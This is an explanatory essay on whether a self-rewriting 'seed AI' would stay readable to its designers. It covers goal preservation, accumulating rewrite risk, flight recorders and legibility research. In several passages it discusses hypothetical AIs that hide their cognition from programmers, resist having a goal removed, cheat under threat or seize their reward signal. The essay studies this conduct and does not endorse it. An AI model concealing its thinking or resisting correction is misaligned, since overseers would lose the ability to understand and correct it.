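# Whether a self-rewriting "seed AI" would have stayed transparent to its designers

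## What a seed AI was, and what it meant for one to be transparent

A seed AI is a computer program that would start as a modest program written by humans and reach general intelligence by repeatedly understanding and rewriting its own code. Nobody has built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had coined the term by 1999 and developed the idea in two long texts from 2001 and 2002.

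The seed AI design seemed to have a safety advantage. People would write the first version, so they should be able to read it, and they might learn the program's goals before it did anything dangerous. One argument holds that this advantage would soon have disappeared, because the program would have revised itself until its designers could no longer understand it. Safety would then have depended on the program keeping the same goals through every rewrite. Two possible replies are that the program could have kept itself readable, or that rewriting was never what makes such systems hard to read. To judge between these views, we need a fairly exact idea of what a seed AI was supposed to be and what it would mean for one to be transparent.

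### A program that rewrites itself

Source code is the text programmers write to create a program. Another program, often a compiler, translates it into instructions that a machine can carry out. Source code is usually stored in an ordinary file, so a program can open its own code, change it and start the changed version. This is self-modification, and the term also covers a program that writes a different program and hands its work over to it. The version that exists after the change is the successor. After enough changes, a successor might share almost no code with the program that people wrote, and it would then count as "the same" AI because of its descent or its goals rather than its text.

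In recursive self-improvement, a program uses its programming skill to improve the part of itself that does the programming. Its successor is a better programmer and may find improvements that the earlier version could not. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom credit the classic statement of this idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky included this repeated self-improvement in his definition of a seed AI from the start. In *Re: AI*, a 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code, can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, and then repeats the redesign with whatever intelligence it has gained.

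*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) gives a fuller account, which distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is the weak kind, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brain has stayed roughly constant for tens of thousands of years. A seed AI would be the strong kind, because the gains would go into the system making the improvements. J. S. Hall, who also analysed self-improving programs, observed that a mind able to build its own equal is not necessarily able to improve without limit. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a ladder, asking whether each rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next.

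Yudkowsky did not expect the loop to create intelligence out of nothing, so he thought the starting program would need many subsystems that people had designed to work together. Each would be crude but not simple, and together they would amount to a "complete but imbecilic mind". He thought the search for one master principle of intelligence had been AI's great mistake, and he regretted that nobody had built on Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program with self-modifying rules.

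The AI would then take over work from the programmers in stages. At first it could do no more than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without changing its design. Later it would understand and improve a few of its own components. After that it might take on a significant share of the work, with the programmers' creativity still driving nearly all the progress, and later still it would make the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, only less well. The published list ends there, though Yudkowsky adds that the AI's contribution would go on to equal and then exceed the human one. Later summaries omit this gradual handover. The wiki entry at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appeared, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its source code "without human intervention". The difference affects how transparent one should expect a seed AI to be, because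 in the 2002 version people work on the program's internals for a long time.

### Why its designers expected to be able to read it

People expected a seed AI to be transparent largely because human programmers would write its first version. A programmer who writes a memory system knows what it is for and how it connects to the other parts. Yudkowsky contrasted this with evolution, which adds small optimisations one at a time and cannot reorganise the whole, whereas human designers can plan several changes together and tidy up afterwards. The early rewrites also looked manageable, because a young AI would understand only small pieces of itself and would improve them against simple performance measures that the programmers supplied.

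Supervision was part of the plan as well. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI that would benefit people, described a cycle of correction. Events inside the AI produce data on the programmers' screen. From these data the programmers form a correct picture of the AI, including its picture of what "Friendly" behaviour is, compare that with their own, and make a change that brings the AI's version closer. Every step after the first depends on the programmers' picture being right. (The same book denies that hand-written code would bind a mature AI merely because people had written it.)

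Yet the book, written in 2001 by the leading advocate of seed AI, also warns designers not to rely on being able to observe the AI's thinking. It models its caution on bridge-building, where a prudent engineer assumes that far more and far heavier traffic will cross than anyone predicts. A table in the book lists "human-observable cognition", which would let people know definitely that the AI was Friendly, as an optimistic assumption. The prudent assumption is opaque cognition, under which the AI would probably succeed if it tried to hide unfriendly thinking.

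The design itself gave another reason to doubt that a seed AI would stay transparent. Yudkowsky likened human programmers to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time, and proposed giving the AI a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, so that it would perceive structure that people have to work out step by step. An AI with such a sense might find its own code clear long after its programmers could no longer follow it, and human oversight depends on people understanding the code.

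The designers of a seed AI hoped that its code would contain much of the explanation for its behaviour, because people had put it there by hand. This would have distinguished it from a neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Programmers don't choose the weights. A training procedure starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them slightly, over a great many examples, until the network's outputs improve. The source code that runs the network may be short and clean, but it specifies how to multiply and add, and contains almost nothing about what the network has learned. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Scientific American points out that such a system could in principle read its own documentation, logs and code and propose changes to them. It still wouldn't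 find an explanation of its behaviour in that code.

### Three things that "transparent" can mean

The hope that a seed AI would stay transparent conflates three properties: people can read its code line by line, understand the algorithm as a whole, and identify the program's goals. Even a very small program can have some of these properties without the others.

In the game of Nim, two players face several heaps of counters. A player's turn consists of removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The following program plays it:

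```
s = 0
for each heap h:
    s = s XOR h
for each heap h:
    if (h XOR s) < h:
        cut h down to (h XOR s), and stop
remove one counter from any heap that is not empty
```

The only unfamiliar operation is XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they agree. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101 in binary), s is 010, or 2. The first heap passes the test because 011 XOR 010 is 001, so the program cuts it from three to one.

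Anyone with a little training can read this code and carry it out by hand, yet they may have no idea why the moves are any good. Understanding the algorithm means grasping the reason, which is a fact about the whole game and isn't in any line of the code. When s is zero, every possible move makes it non-zero; when s is non-zero, some move makes it zero; and an empty table has s equal to zero. A player who once leaves a zero can therefore leave one after every turn, including the turn that empties the table.

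That person still cannot say what the program is for, because the same code could be meant to win at Nim or to lose at reverse Nim, in which taking the last counter loses. A designer who wanted to let children win at reverse Nim could use exactly the code above, since from any position where s is non-zero, the program will end up taking the last counter.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar point about a toaster. Its purpose exists only in its designer's mind, which is why it will set fire to a cloth as readily as it browns bread. They argue that a general AI, to act safely in situations its makers never imagined, must work out the distant consequences of its actions and choose among them. To do that, it needs a goal system, which is an internal representation of the outcomes it prefers. So a seed AI's aim, unlike the Nim program's, would be represented inside the machine.

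Labels are a poor guide to finding that fact. *Creating Friendly AI* illustrates goals with a thermostat that switches on cooling at 74 degrees and heating at 72. It steers the room towards 73, although neither rule contains that number. Yudkowsky later diagrams a mind making a choice, and cautions that a box marked "Goal B" need not correspond to any single data structure and might stand for a tangle of memories and abstracted experience. The 2002 paper repeats the AI researcher Drew McDermott's old complaint about programs whose parts have suggestive names: a token spelled "hamburger" carries no more knowledge of hamburgers than one spelled "G0025". An inspector who found a variable called "goal" in a seed AI's source code might therefore learn very little from it.

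Understanding the algorithm would also be much harder for a seed AI than for Nim. In Yudkowsky's theory, code is only the lowest of five levels, with sensory systems, concepts, thoughts and deliberation above it. He thought equating a real AI with a program was as mistaken as equating a person with a single cell, because the complexity that matters lies well above the code. A seed AI would also learn, and in *Re: Seed AI milestones* Yudkowsky distinguished changes to a mind's content from changes to its source code. Both affect what an inspector can see. A program that never changed its own code could still acquire concepts and habits that no reader of the source would predict, so learning alone would probably have made a seed AI somewhat less transparent before any rewriting began.

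### Transparency as a requirement

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the general case for transparency with an imaginary bank that uses a machine-learning program to approve mortgages. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank answers that the program is not given applicants' race. But approvals for black applicants have been falling, and when investigators submit ten equally qualified applications, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, or the product of simulated evolution, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of explicit tests) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that AI programs that take over social functions should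 be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. They also want predictability, resistance to manipulation and clear responsibility for failures.

The bank example is a thought experiment, and it makes only a limited case for transparency. Testing the program's behaviour is enough to expose the discrimination, and the bank could then switch the program off. To repair it, the bank needs to know the cause, which inspection provides. The bank's program also doesn't change while the auditor reads it, whereas a seed AI would have to pass the same audit again after each rewrite.

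The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, but they had good grounds for confidence that the moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that assurance about a general AI would have to take this form. Because nobody could check its behaviour in every situation, people would have to verify what it was trying to do. Inspecting its design might show that it was looking for solutions people would call ethical, without showing which one it would find. Of the properties that the Nim program separates, this kind of assurance chiefly requires identifiable goals, and readable code is at most a means of identifying them.

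Rewriting could damage one kind of transparency without damaging the others. An optimising compiler can make every line of a program hard to read without changing its algorithm or purpose. A successor might have tidy, well-labelled code but use a method no human mathematician could explain, or it might keep a plain statement of its goals even if nobody could follow the rest of its workings. Which of the three kinds of transparency would have survived repeated rewriting, and would losing the others have mattered?

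## The case that transparency would have been temporary

The argument that a seed AI would soon have become unreadable draws on a theory in Yudkowsky's 2001 book about which features of a program survive rewriting, and on later work about how errors build up. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. A seed AI can change any part of its own program, and to reach general intelligence by self-improvement it would have to change most of it, many times over.
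2. A feature lasts through this process only if the AI represents the feature in its picture of itself and its goals give it a reason to keep the feature.
3. The features that make code readable to people do little for a program that writes code for its own use, so its goals would ordinarily give it no reason to keep them.
4. Therefore, after enough rewrites, people could no longer learn from the program's internals how it works or what it aims at.
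5. Neither constraints that people had imposed nor tests of the program's behaviour could then take the place of inspection.
6. Therefore the safety of the later versions would have to rest on goal preservation: each successor would have to pursue the same goals as the version that wrote it.

### Which features survive

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that an infant seed AI might only make blind changes to bits of its own code, whereas a mature one could run any machine instruction and alter any byte of memory it could see. Suppose a programmer adds a routine that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence against it. A young AI will accept this belief, but once the AI can form beliefs about its own beliefs, it will notice the anomaly and correct it.

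Yudkowsky concluded that a design feature must meet two conditions to persist. The AI's self-image, its working description of its own design, must include the feature, or some other change will eventually overwrite it. The AI's goals must also give it a reason to keep the feature, or the AI will discard it as dead code. Early on, the recorded reason may be only that the programmers recommended the feature, but he expected the AI or the programmers to supply a proper justification later.

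His example is a sorting algorithm. A naive method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring entries can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, while a good method needs about 20 million. If someone replaces the AI's fast routine with a slow one, the AI will switch back when it detects the change. If they also erase its memory of the fast routine, it will eventually find and use the fastest method it can. If they delete the sorting function, the AI will write a new one when it detects the gap, unless the deletion has crippled it. It doesn't matter who thought of the fast routine first, because the AI would have invented it anyway.

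In this example, the AI restores a fast way of sorting. It has no reason to restore the helpful names, the comment on each step or the textbook layout that the programmer's version may have had. Yudkowsky was not discussing readability, but his example shows how a program could be very stable in what it does while losing everything that made it easy to read.

The same theory covers code that people write to control the AI. Yudkowsky held that "code has no privileged status", because a human-written line is only evidence that some human thought it was a good idea. A programmer who wants the AI to crave ice cream will do no better by writing the craving into the source code than by typing at the console that the AI should have it. If the message wouldn't persuade the AI, the code won't last either. He made this claim about the kind of goal system he proposed, in which the AI examines where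 its own code came from and whether that origin justifies it. A cruder program might keep obeying the line indefinitely.

He went further and claimed that the finished implementation would have "little or no sensitivity to initial conditions", so that different teams could start with different programs and arrive at much the same design, as long as each program worked well enough to improve itself. This is plausible for sorting, where anyone can measure speed, but less so for a whole mind. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, observes that changes to general-purpose software bring gains in some areas and losses in others, and asks how one would rank a system that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. Programs facing such trade-offs could settle on quite different designs, and some of the original human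 structure might survive in them by historical accident. Still, the argument about transparency depends only on the weaker claim that nothing protects a feature the AI has no use for, which could be true even if designs didn't all converge.

### Code with no human reader

Much of what programmers call good style aids human memory. A variable name such as `total_price` reminds the next reader what a number stands for, but a compiler normally discards the name and the machine uses a numerical address. The compiler also discards comments, the notes programmers leave for one another in ordinary language. Programmers divide large programs into modules, each with its own job and a narrow connection to the rest, partly because nobody can keep a million lines in mind at once. These divisions can slow a program down, since data has to pass through the connections and one module may repeat another's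 checks. An AI that could keep track of far more at once could merge modules wherever that saved time.

People also build software out of concepts they already have, such as an edge in an image or a noun in a sentence, but a program might do better with categories that have no name in any language. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein expects an AI to manipulate representations of code directly, whereas people have to use images and verbal sounds. Yudkowsky had already listed AI-generated concepts and memories among "non-human-readable material".

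If the Nim program only ever had to play with three heaps of up to seven counters, there would be 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions. A successor could store a good move for each one in a table, and looking moves up might well be faster than calculating them. Anyone can read an entry such as "with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, cut the first heap to one." But the table doesn't contain the XOR rule, which explains why the moves work. The old program needed the rule to fill in the table, and once the table was complete the rule was dead code. People who had kept a copy of the old program could still explain the new one. After several more changes of method, their old copies might be of little help.

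Yampolskiy thinks that most of a self-improving program's source code may change from one generation to the next. He distinguishes this from obfuscation, which disguises code to protect it from reverse engineering or to hide a virus from detection software. Obfuscation keeps the underlying algorithm, so undoing it reveals a design that some person made. Recursive self-improvement could repeatedly replace the algorithm itself with a completely different approach, and an analyst who untangled the resulting code would find a design that no person had ever understood.

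Yampolskiy thought it unproven that such software was even possible. Ordinary optimisation soon stops producing gains. He suggests that if programmers apply a speed-optimising program to its own code, the first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes nothing would change. A seed AI that stalled in this way might well stay readable, but it wouldn't have reached general intelligence by rewriting itself, so the argument that transparency would have been temporary doesn't apply to it.

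The assumption that an AI removes whatever it doesn't want has a weakness. Comments don't slow a running program, and deleting them takes some effort, so an indifferent AI might leave them in. But it would have no reason to update them, and a comment that describes code from a hundred versions ago is worse than none. Modules are more likely to last, because any programmer, human or artificial, can test a change more easily if its effects stay in one place, though an AI might draw the boundaries between modules where no human would. The word "ordinarily" in the third premise also matters, because designers could try to give the AI a reason to stay readable, as Yudkowsky did with a rule against concealing its thinking from its programmers.

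### From lost transparency to goal preservation

If people could no longer read the program, they might still constrain it. Yudkowsky rejected constraints that the AI's goals did not support, since the AI would treat them like the green-sky routine. The designers would need a second inhibition to protect the first, and perhaps a third to protect the second, and every improvement in the AI's intelligence would threaten the whole arrangement. Yampolskiy likewise thinks that an AI would probably strip out programmed constraints as it became smarter and more rational. This reasoning works best against constraints inside the code. An AI on a computer without a network connection can't remove that constraint by editing itself. Yudkowsky discounted such barriers because a cautious designer should assume they will fail. That is sensible engineering practice, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

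Testing has a different limitation. Fallenstein told MIRI that the question about an early rewrite is whether it will lead to the intended results much later, when the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the later AI's resources.

By 2004 this line of thought had become a design requirement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made the first problem on his list for Friendly AI that of maintaining a "well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". An invariant is a property that stays the same while other things change. Here it is the outcome the program is trying to bring about, while the code, algorithms and hardware may all change.

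The invariant has to be abstract because preserving a piece of text is not enough. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of the source code, such as the encoded goals and the module that verifies rewrites, must pass unchanged from one generation to the next, like stretches of DNA that many related species share. People could at least still read those parts. But suppose they include an instruction to make people happy, and a rewrite elsewhere changes the AI's concept of happiness. The AI would then have a different goal, even though the text of the instruction was the same. The parts of the program that interpret the goal therefore need as much protection as the text that states it.

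### Why the AI would not simply delete its goals

A seed AI that can edit anything can edit its goals, but Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a Friendly AI would have no motive to delete them when they got in its way. The AI knows that its future actions will follow from its goal system, so it can predict that if it adds a harmful goal, its later self will probably do harm. It judges this prediction by its current goals, which make harm undesirable, so it doesn't make the change. Its goals could be "in the way" only if it wanted something else more, as a dieter might want food more than the diet, and the objection that it would delete its goals doesn't explain where this other desire would come from.

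Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to make justified changes to its goal system, as a thoughtful person would, so the reply doesn't depend on blocking the AI's access to its goals. He saw the designer's task as getting the AI to recognise bad changes as bad. Omohundro (2008) later argued more generally that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions (the rules by which they score outcomes) from modification.

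Both writers allow exceptions. Yudkowsky mentions an AI whose owner threatens to destroy it unless it changes its goals. Complying might then serve its present goals better than refusing, though cheating undetected would serve them better still. Yampolskiy describes Orseau and Ring's "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent accepts a damaging change to itself in return for a large enough reward. He also disagrees with the general optimism, and thinks that rational self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity would "wirehead", or seize control of their own reward signal and neglect the outcomes it was supposed to track. One could answer that such an AI was pursuing the signal all along, so its goals survived and its designers had misunderstood them.

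An AI motivated to preserve its goals would also preserve bad ones. Yudkowsky considers an AI with three top-level goals whose programmers decide to remove one. The AI expects its successor to work towards all three goals if it prevents the change, but only two if it permits the change. The first outcome is better by its current standards, so it resists. His remedy was to have the AI treat its stated goals as uncertain hypotheses about what it ought to pursue, so that a correction from the programmers would count as information. An AI designed this way would preserve the aim that its goals are meant to approximate, and its willingness to be corrected about that aim, rather than the current list of goals.

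The reply about motive establishes only that the AI would try to preserve its goals, no matter how they are represented. The AI could still make a mistake when writing a successor meant to share them.

### How small risks accumulate

Yudkowsky was making this point arithmetically by 2012. Suppose that each rewrite carries a small chance *p* of corrupting the goals, and that this chance is independent of how the earlier rewrites went. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a billion and the AI rewrites itself a billion times, the chance of survival is about 0.37, so the goals fail somewhere along the way with a probability of about 63 per cent. Small differences in *p* matter a great deal:

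| Chance of corruption at each rewrite | Chance of at least one corruption in a billion rewrites |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% |

The last row matches the figure that Fallenstein told MIRI would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. Engineers could not confirm such a figure by testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in 100 billion, they would need roughly 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

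The conclusion depends heavily on the number of rewrites, which is a guess. Over a thousand rewrites, a risk of one in a billion each time adds up to only one in a million. Many rewrites, such as a faster sorting routine, would also leave the AI's goals alone, so the relevant number is how many rewrites could cause catastrophe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post that introduces research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies the argument to these rewrites, which might, for instance, affect how the AI represents or interprets its goals.

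The post proposes to avoid the accumulation by making the rewrites share a single source of error. A mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms, the assumptions from which it starts. If the AI accepts a rewrite only when it has a valid proof that the goals survive, and every proof uses the same axioms, then the main risk is that the axioms are false, and the AI runs that risk once. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they are false, the chance of failure is 1 per cent whether the AI makes one rewrite or a billion. If each rewrite instead carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of failure would reach 63 per cent after a hundred rewrites.

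A chip can still malfunction, but computer hardware is highly predictable, and Fallenstein thought error-correcting techniques could make such faults extremely rare. The proposal doesn't guarantee complete safety, and its usefulness depends on whether a program could find the proofs, which is a separate problem in logic.

Even without shared axioms, the total risk could stay small over many rewrites. If the risk were 1 in 100 at the first rewrite, 1 in 1,000 at the second, and ten times smaller again at each later one, the total would stay below 1.2 per cent however long the AI continued. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested a related tool, the martingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose a martingale starts at 0.99, always lies between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 if it ever gets there. Its average value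 must remain 0.99 at every later step, so the chance that it has reached 0 can never exceed 1 per cent. If one could measure the health of a goal system by such a quantity, a billion risky rewrites might be tolerable, but it is hard to say what the quantity would be. Fallenstein accepted that the idea allowed slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but replied that most rewrites would still require extremely high confidence.

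A cleverer successor might also repair its predecessors' mistakes. Yudkowsky predicts this for the sorting routine, since every version benefits from sorting quickly. But if a rewrite changes the system's goals, the successor will judge by the new goals and see restoring the old ones as a mistake. Yudkowsky hoped that a sound core, a real wish to be Friendly, could correct any number of errors nearer the surface. If he was right, the accumulation argument applies only to errors that reach the core, which may be much rarer. Yampolskiy is less hopeful about errors in general, because bugs that don't hurt a program's performance are very hard to detect. He worries that they could build up over generations, like mutations, until the program misjudges its own successors.

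People change throughout their lives without any proofs, and most keep recognisable values, but this is weak evidence that a seed AI's goals would hold. In the same MIRI interview, the interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, described his own change from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism. It altered how he handled evidence and argument but, as far as anyone knows, not the basic learning algorithms of his brain. Fallenstein added that even large changes of human opinion stay within narrow limits. People become environmentalists or stop being environmentalists, but nobody comes to believe that morality requires every household tool to be triangular. A seed AI would change the machinery that sets those limits.

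### What inspecting the seed would still achieve

The reasoning behind goal preservation works like a proof by induction, which mathematicians use to show that something is true of every whole number. They prove it for the first number, the base case, and then prove that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. For a seed AI, the base case is that the first version has the right goals, and the inductive step is that any version with the right goals writes a successor that also has them. If both hold, every later version has the right goals, including versions that no human can read.

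Temporary transparency is useful on this account because people can check the base case by reading the seed. Without the base case, the inductive step is worthless or even harmful. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity includes building an AI that preserves its invariant almost perfectly when its designers don't understand what they have chosen. In one example, people train an AI to make humans smile, and it acquires a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Perfect goal preservation would carry that error from the seed into every later version.

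Good goals in the seed would not be enough, however, because a well-meaning but careless program could give its first successor the wrong goals. Each version has to pass on both the right goals and a reliable way of checking its own successor. Anyone inspecting the seed would therefore have to examine its rule for approving rewrites as well as its goals.

The programmers could also inspect the AI more than once. The seed's first goals might be little more than a note that the programmers know best, which would leave little to check. If the code is still readable after the AI has developed its own concepts of harm and benefit, they can examine that version and treat it as a new base case. The last version they can understand is in one respect the most valuable to inspect, because it leaves the least development unexamined.

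In 2004 Yudkowsky thought the base case was the hard part and called preserving an invariant "relatively straightforward" in theory. But nine years later *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* called it an open problem to find the basic criterion by which an AI that reasons with probabilities should approve its own modifications. The invariant also has to survive every rewrite, including those made by the most complicated versions. Yampolskiy notes that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that a program that starts with a complete understanding of itself might lose it as it grows more complex. If that happened at version 10,000, even a perfect inspection of the seed wouldn't assure the designers about version 10,001.

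## The case that the AI could have kept itself transparent

The prediction that a seed AI would become unreadable assumes that the AI has no reason to stay readable. Its designers could have tried to give it one by making openness towards people one of its goals. They could also have kept a readable specification of what the program must do and accepted a faster version only with proof that it met the specification. Omohundro (2008) suggested in *The Basic AI Drives* that a self-improving system would make its goals explicit of its own accord unless something stopped it.

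### A rule against concealment

Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 that a young AI should follow the rule "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." He called this an ethical injunction, meaning a rule that allows no exceptions because anyone who breaks it is more likely to be mistaken than right. People treat "the end does not justify the means" the same way, because those who thought their own case was special have so often been wrong. An AI might not share the human tendency to overrate oneself, but a young one may still misjudge when to break the rule because it is ignorant or badly built.

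Suppose such an AI concludes that it ought to hide something. It could be right, because the programmers might have misunderstood its goals and be about to damage them. But an AI whose goals had already gone wrong would reach the same conclusion, perhaps by identical reasoning. Yudkowsky judged the second case more likely and more disastrous. As an invented example, suppose one young AI in 100 acquires bad goals and decides to hide them, while one in 1,000 has good goals and correctly decides to hide something. Then ten out of every eleven AIs that decide to hide something have bad goals. An AI that knows this, and can't tell by introspection which group it belongs to, does better to decide in advance never to hide anything.

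According to the 2001 theory of which features persist, the rule would last only if the AI understood the reason for it, and this takes a lot of knowledge. The AI needs a model of the programmers and their beliefs, especially their beliefs about the AI. It has to understand that the data on their screens shape those beliefs, and recognise when a plan would leave them with a false or incomplete picture. It must also know that the programmers' cycle of correction depends on this picture, and regard its own goals as open to correction.

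The AI must also be able to imagine a later version of itself that grew out of its present knowledge and goals, has failed badly, and wants to hide the failure. It can then work out which safeguard it should want. Ideally, the safeguard would stop only unjustified concealment. But if it relied on the later version to judge which concealment was unjustified, it would miss most of the danger, because that version's judgement may have failed. So the AI should prefer a safeguard that stops all concealment to having none, even though it will occasionally stop concealment that is justified.

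Yudkowsky admitted that programmers would need considerable effort even to sketch this model for the AI. But the model would let the AI extend the rule to cases nobody had listed. It would see that it shouldn't disable the interface through which people change it, or arrange its data so that people misread it. If someone deleted the safeguard, the AI would rebuild it, much as it would rewrite a missing sorting routine. He thought it would do so even if the deletion removed every idea it had about concealment, provided those ideas had rested on facts about the world. The AI could learn again that programs sometimes fail and that a failed program may hide its failure, and it would then restore the safeguard.

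He didn't expect the AI to see this as an imposition. It would presumably recommend safeguards for another new and untested AI, and it should do the same after examining its own code.

The rule forbids hiding, however, and an AI that merges its modules to save time can make its code hard to read without hiding anything. The reason for the rule still applies, because programmers who can't follow the AI can't form a correct picture of it, however honest it has been. An AI that understood this would have some reason to keep its code readable, or at least to explain it. Its designers might also have restricted it to a readable form from the start, as the builders of AERA, a later research system, tried to do with the small models it writes for itself. But readable code may be slower, and the 2001 proposal doesn't settle how much speed the AI should give up.

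Yudkowsky also expected the rule to expire. He could easily imagine wanting an AI far more intelligent than any human to conceal its actions from him. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably malfunctioned. He tentatively proposed letting the AI ignore the rule once it had more than human intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error", reasoning that an AI wouldn't overestimate its intelligence just because the rule was inconvenient. So even the main proposal for making a seed AI want to be transparent applied only early in its development.

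An AI's wish to stay transparent protects people only while its goals are intact, but people need transparency mainly in case those goals fail. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI whose goals had failed would probably ignore the rule, and that one still Friendly enough to obey it would probably not need it. His argument about rebuilding has the same limit, since an AI with bad goals would have no reason to replace a missing safeguard.

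An AI that had lost the wish to stay transparent would not regain it by learning what its designers had wanted. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that starts with alien preferences will very likely keep them, even when it fully understands what people intended.

An AI with bad goals might still have a selfish reason to be open. As long as its programmers could switch it off and were good at catching lies, showing them its goals could be the best way to earn their trust. This reason would weaken as the AI became harder to switch off and better at lying, so it would be least reliable in the most capable versions.

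Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion from his concession. He thought the rule was mainly useful for letting people and a sound AI guard together against the failure of a later version. They could build something that the later version could not undo.

### Recording the AI's thoughts

The most thorough device he considered was a "flight recorder", which would record every input to the AI, including every change to its source code, with timing accurate to one tick of the computer's clock. If the computer were fully deterministic, it would do the same thing whenever it received the same inputs at the same moments, so engineers could later rerun the AI's history and reconstruct its exact state at any instant.

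Suppose an AI decides at 12:00 to disguise its intentions and finishes by 12:01. Someone who inspects it at 12:02 will see a normal goal system. With a flight recorder, they can examine the AI as it was at 12:00, even ten years later with better tools. To stay hidden, the AI would have to defeat every method of analysis that people ever invent. Rerunning the recorded history would also confirm that nothing outside the record had affected the AI, not even radiation flipping a single bit.

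The recorder would have to be running before the AI could first read its own source code, or form concepts and memories complex enough to act as programs. It would also have to cover any earlier AI that passed such material on. Engineers would need storage that neither they nor the AI could overwrite, and they would have to capture incoming data at a point the AI couldn't control. They could not trust any analysis tool that the AI had touched, so people would have to write all the tools without its help, even though it would by then be an expert programmer. Yudkowsky expected programmers to find this extremely onerous.

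Replaying the AI's entire history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began. For a three-year-old project, that could mean another three years, possibly on hardware that no longer existed. Regular snapshots would help, because engineers could start from the last one before the moment they wanted to examine. With weekly snapshots, reconstructing a moment on the sixth day would take at most six days' worth of the AI's computing. Yudkowsky thought that only very large and well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and that it would reduce anxiety much more than risk, but he still thought it worthwhile for anyone with the money.

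A flight recorder helps against deception but does little about complexity, because a perfect copy of version 10,000 is as hard to read as the original. The recorder would help most if the AI first planned to hide early on, when people could still understand its thoughts but happened not to be looking.

Yudkowsky therefore also described a "poor man's flight recorder". The AI and its programmers would together build a subsystem that automatically summarised the AI's thoughts in a form people could read and wrote them to storage the AI couldn't alter. If the AI decided to hide something, the log would record that decision before the AI could act on it. This works only if the log is detailed enough to capture the wish to hide, a person using trusted tools can recognise it, and the entry reaches storage before the AI has planned and carried out the concealment. Given these conditions, he rated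 the log as better than nothing.

Self-modification would make all of these conditions harder to meet. A redesigned AI might hold an intention in a form the old summariser doesn't cover, or in concepts with no human equivalent. A faster one might act before the log had recorded its thought. Each major redesign would require a new summariser, and perhaps only the AI would understand the new design well enough to write it.

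Still, the log partly resolves the objection about intact goals. The injunction always depends on the AI's goodwill, but the log depends on it only while the AI is helping to build the summariser. After that, the log protects people for as long as the summariser fits the AI's design and nobody can tamper with the storage. How much it protects them depends on how often the AI redesigns the part of itself that thinks.

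### What a readable record costs

The closest thing to such a log that anyone has tested is the reasoning that many of today's language models write out in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another program can monitor this text. The comparison with a seed AI is loose, because these models are neural networks, and the text is part of their output rather than a direct record of their internal workings. It may leave out part of what determined the answer. But researchers can still use it to study what happens to a readable record when training rewards good results.

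Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people working under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution.

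As the game went on, people also found the helpful solutions easier to check, although only the small model had judged them during training. This method gave up roughly half of the accuracy improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. The work is old and used school problems, so the figure of one half isn't a reliable guide to other cases, but it does show that a designer can gain legibility by accepting a smaller improvement in accuracy.

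Keeping a model legible can also reduce its capability much less. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model trained mainly on whether its answers were right had begun to mix languages in its reasoning. The developers added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text more readable and the model slightly less capable. But keeping to one language is a fairly shallow sort of legibility, since someone can read every word of an argument without being able to check it.

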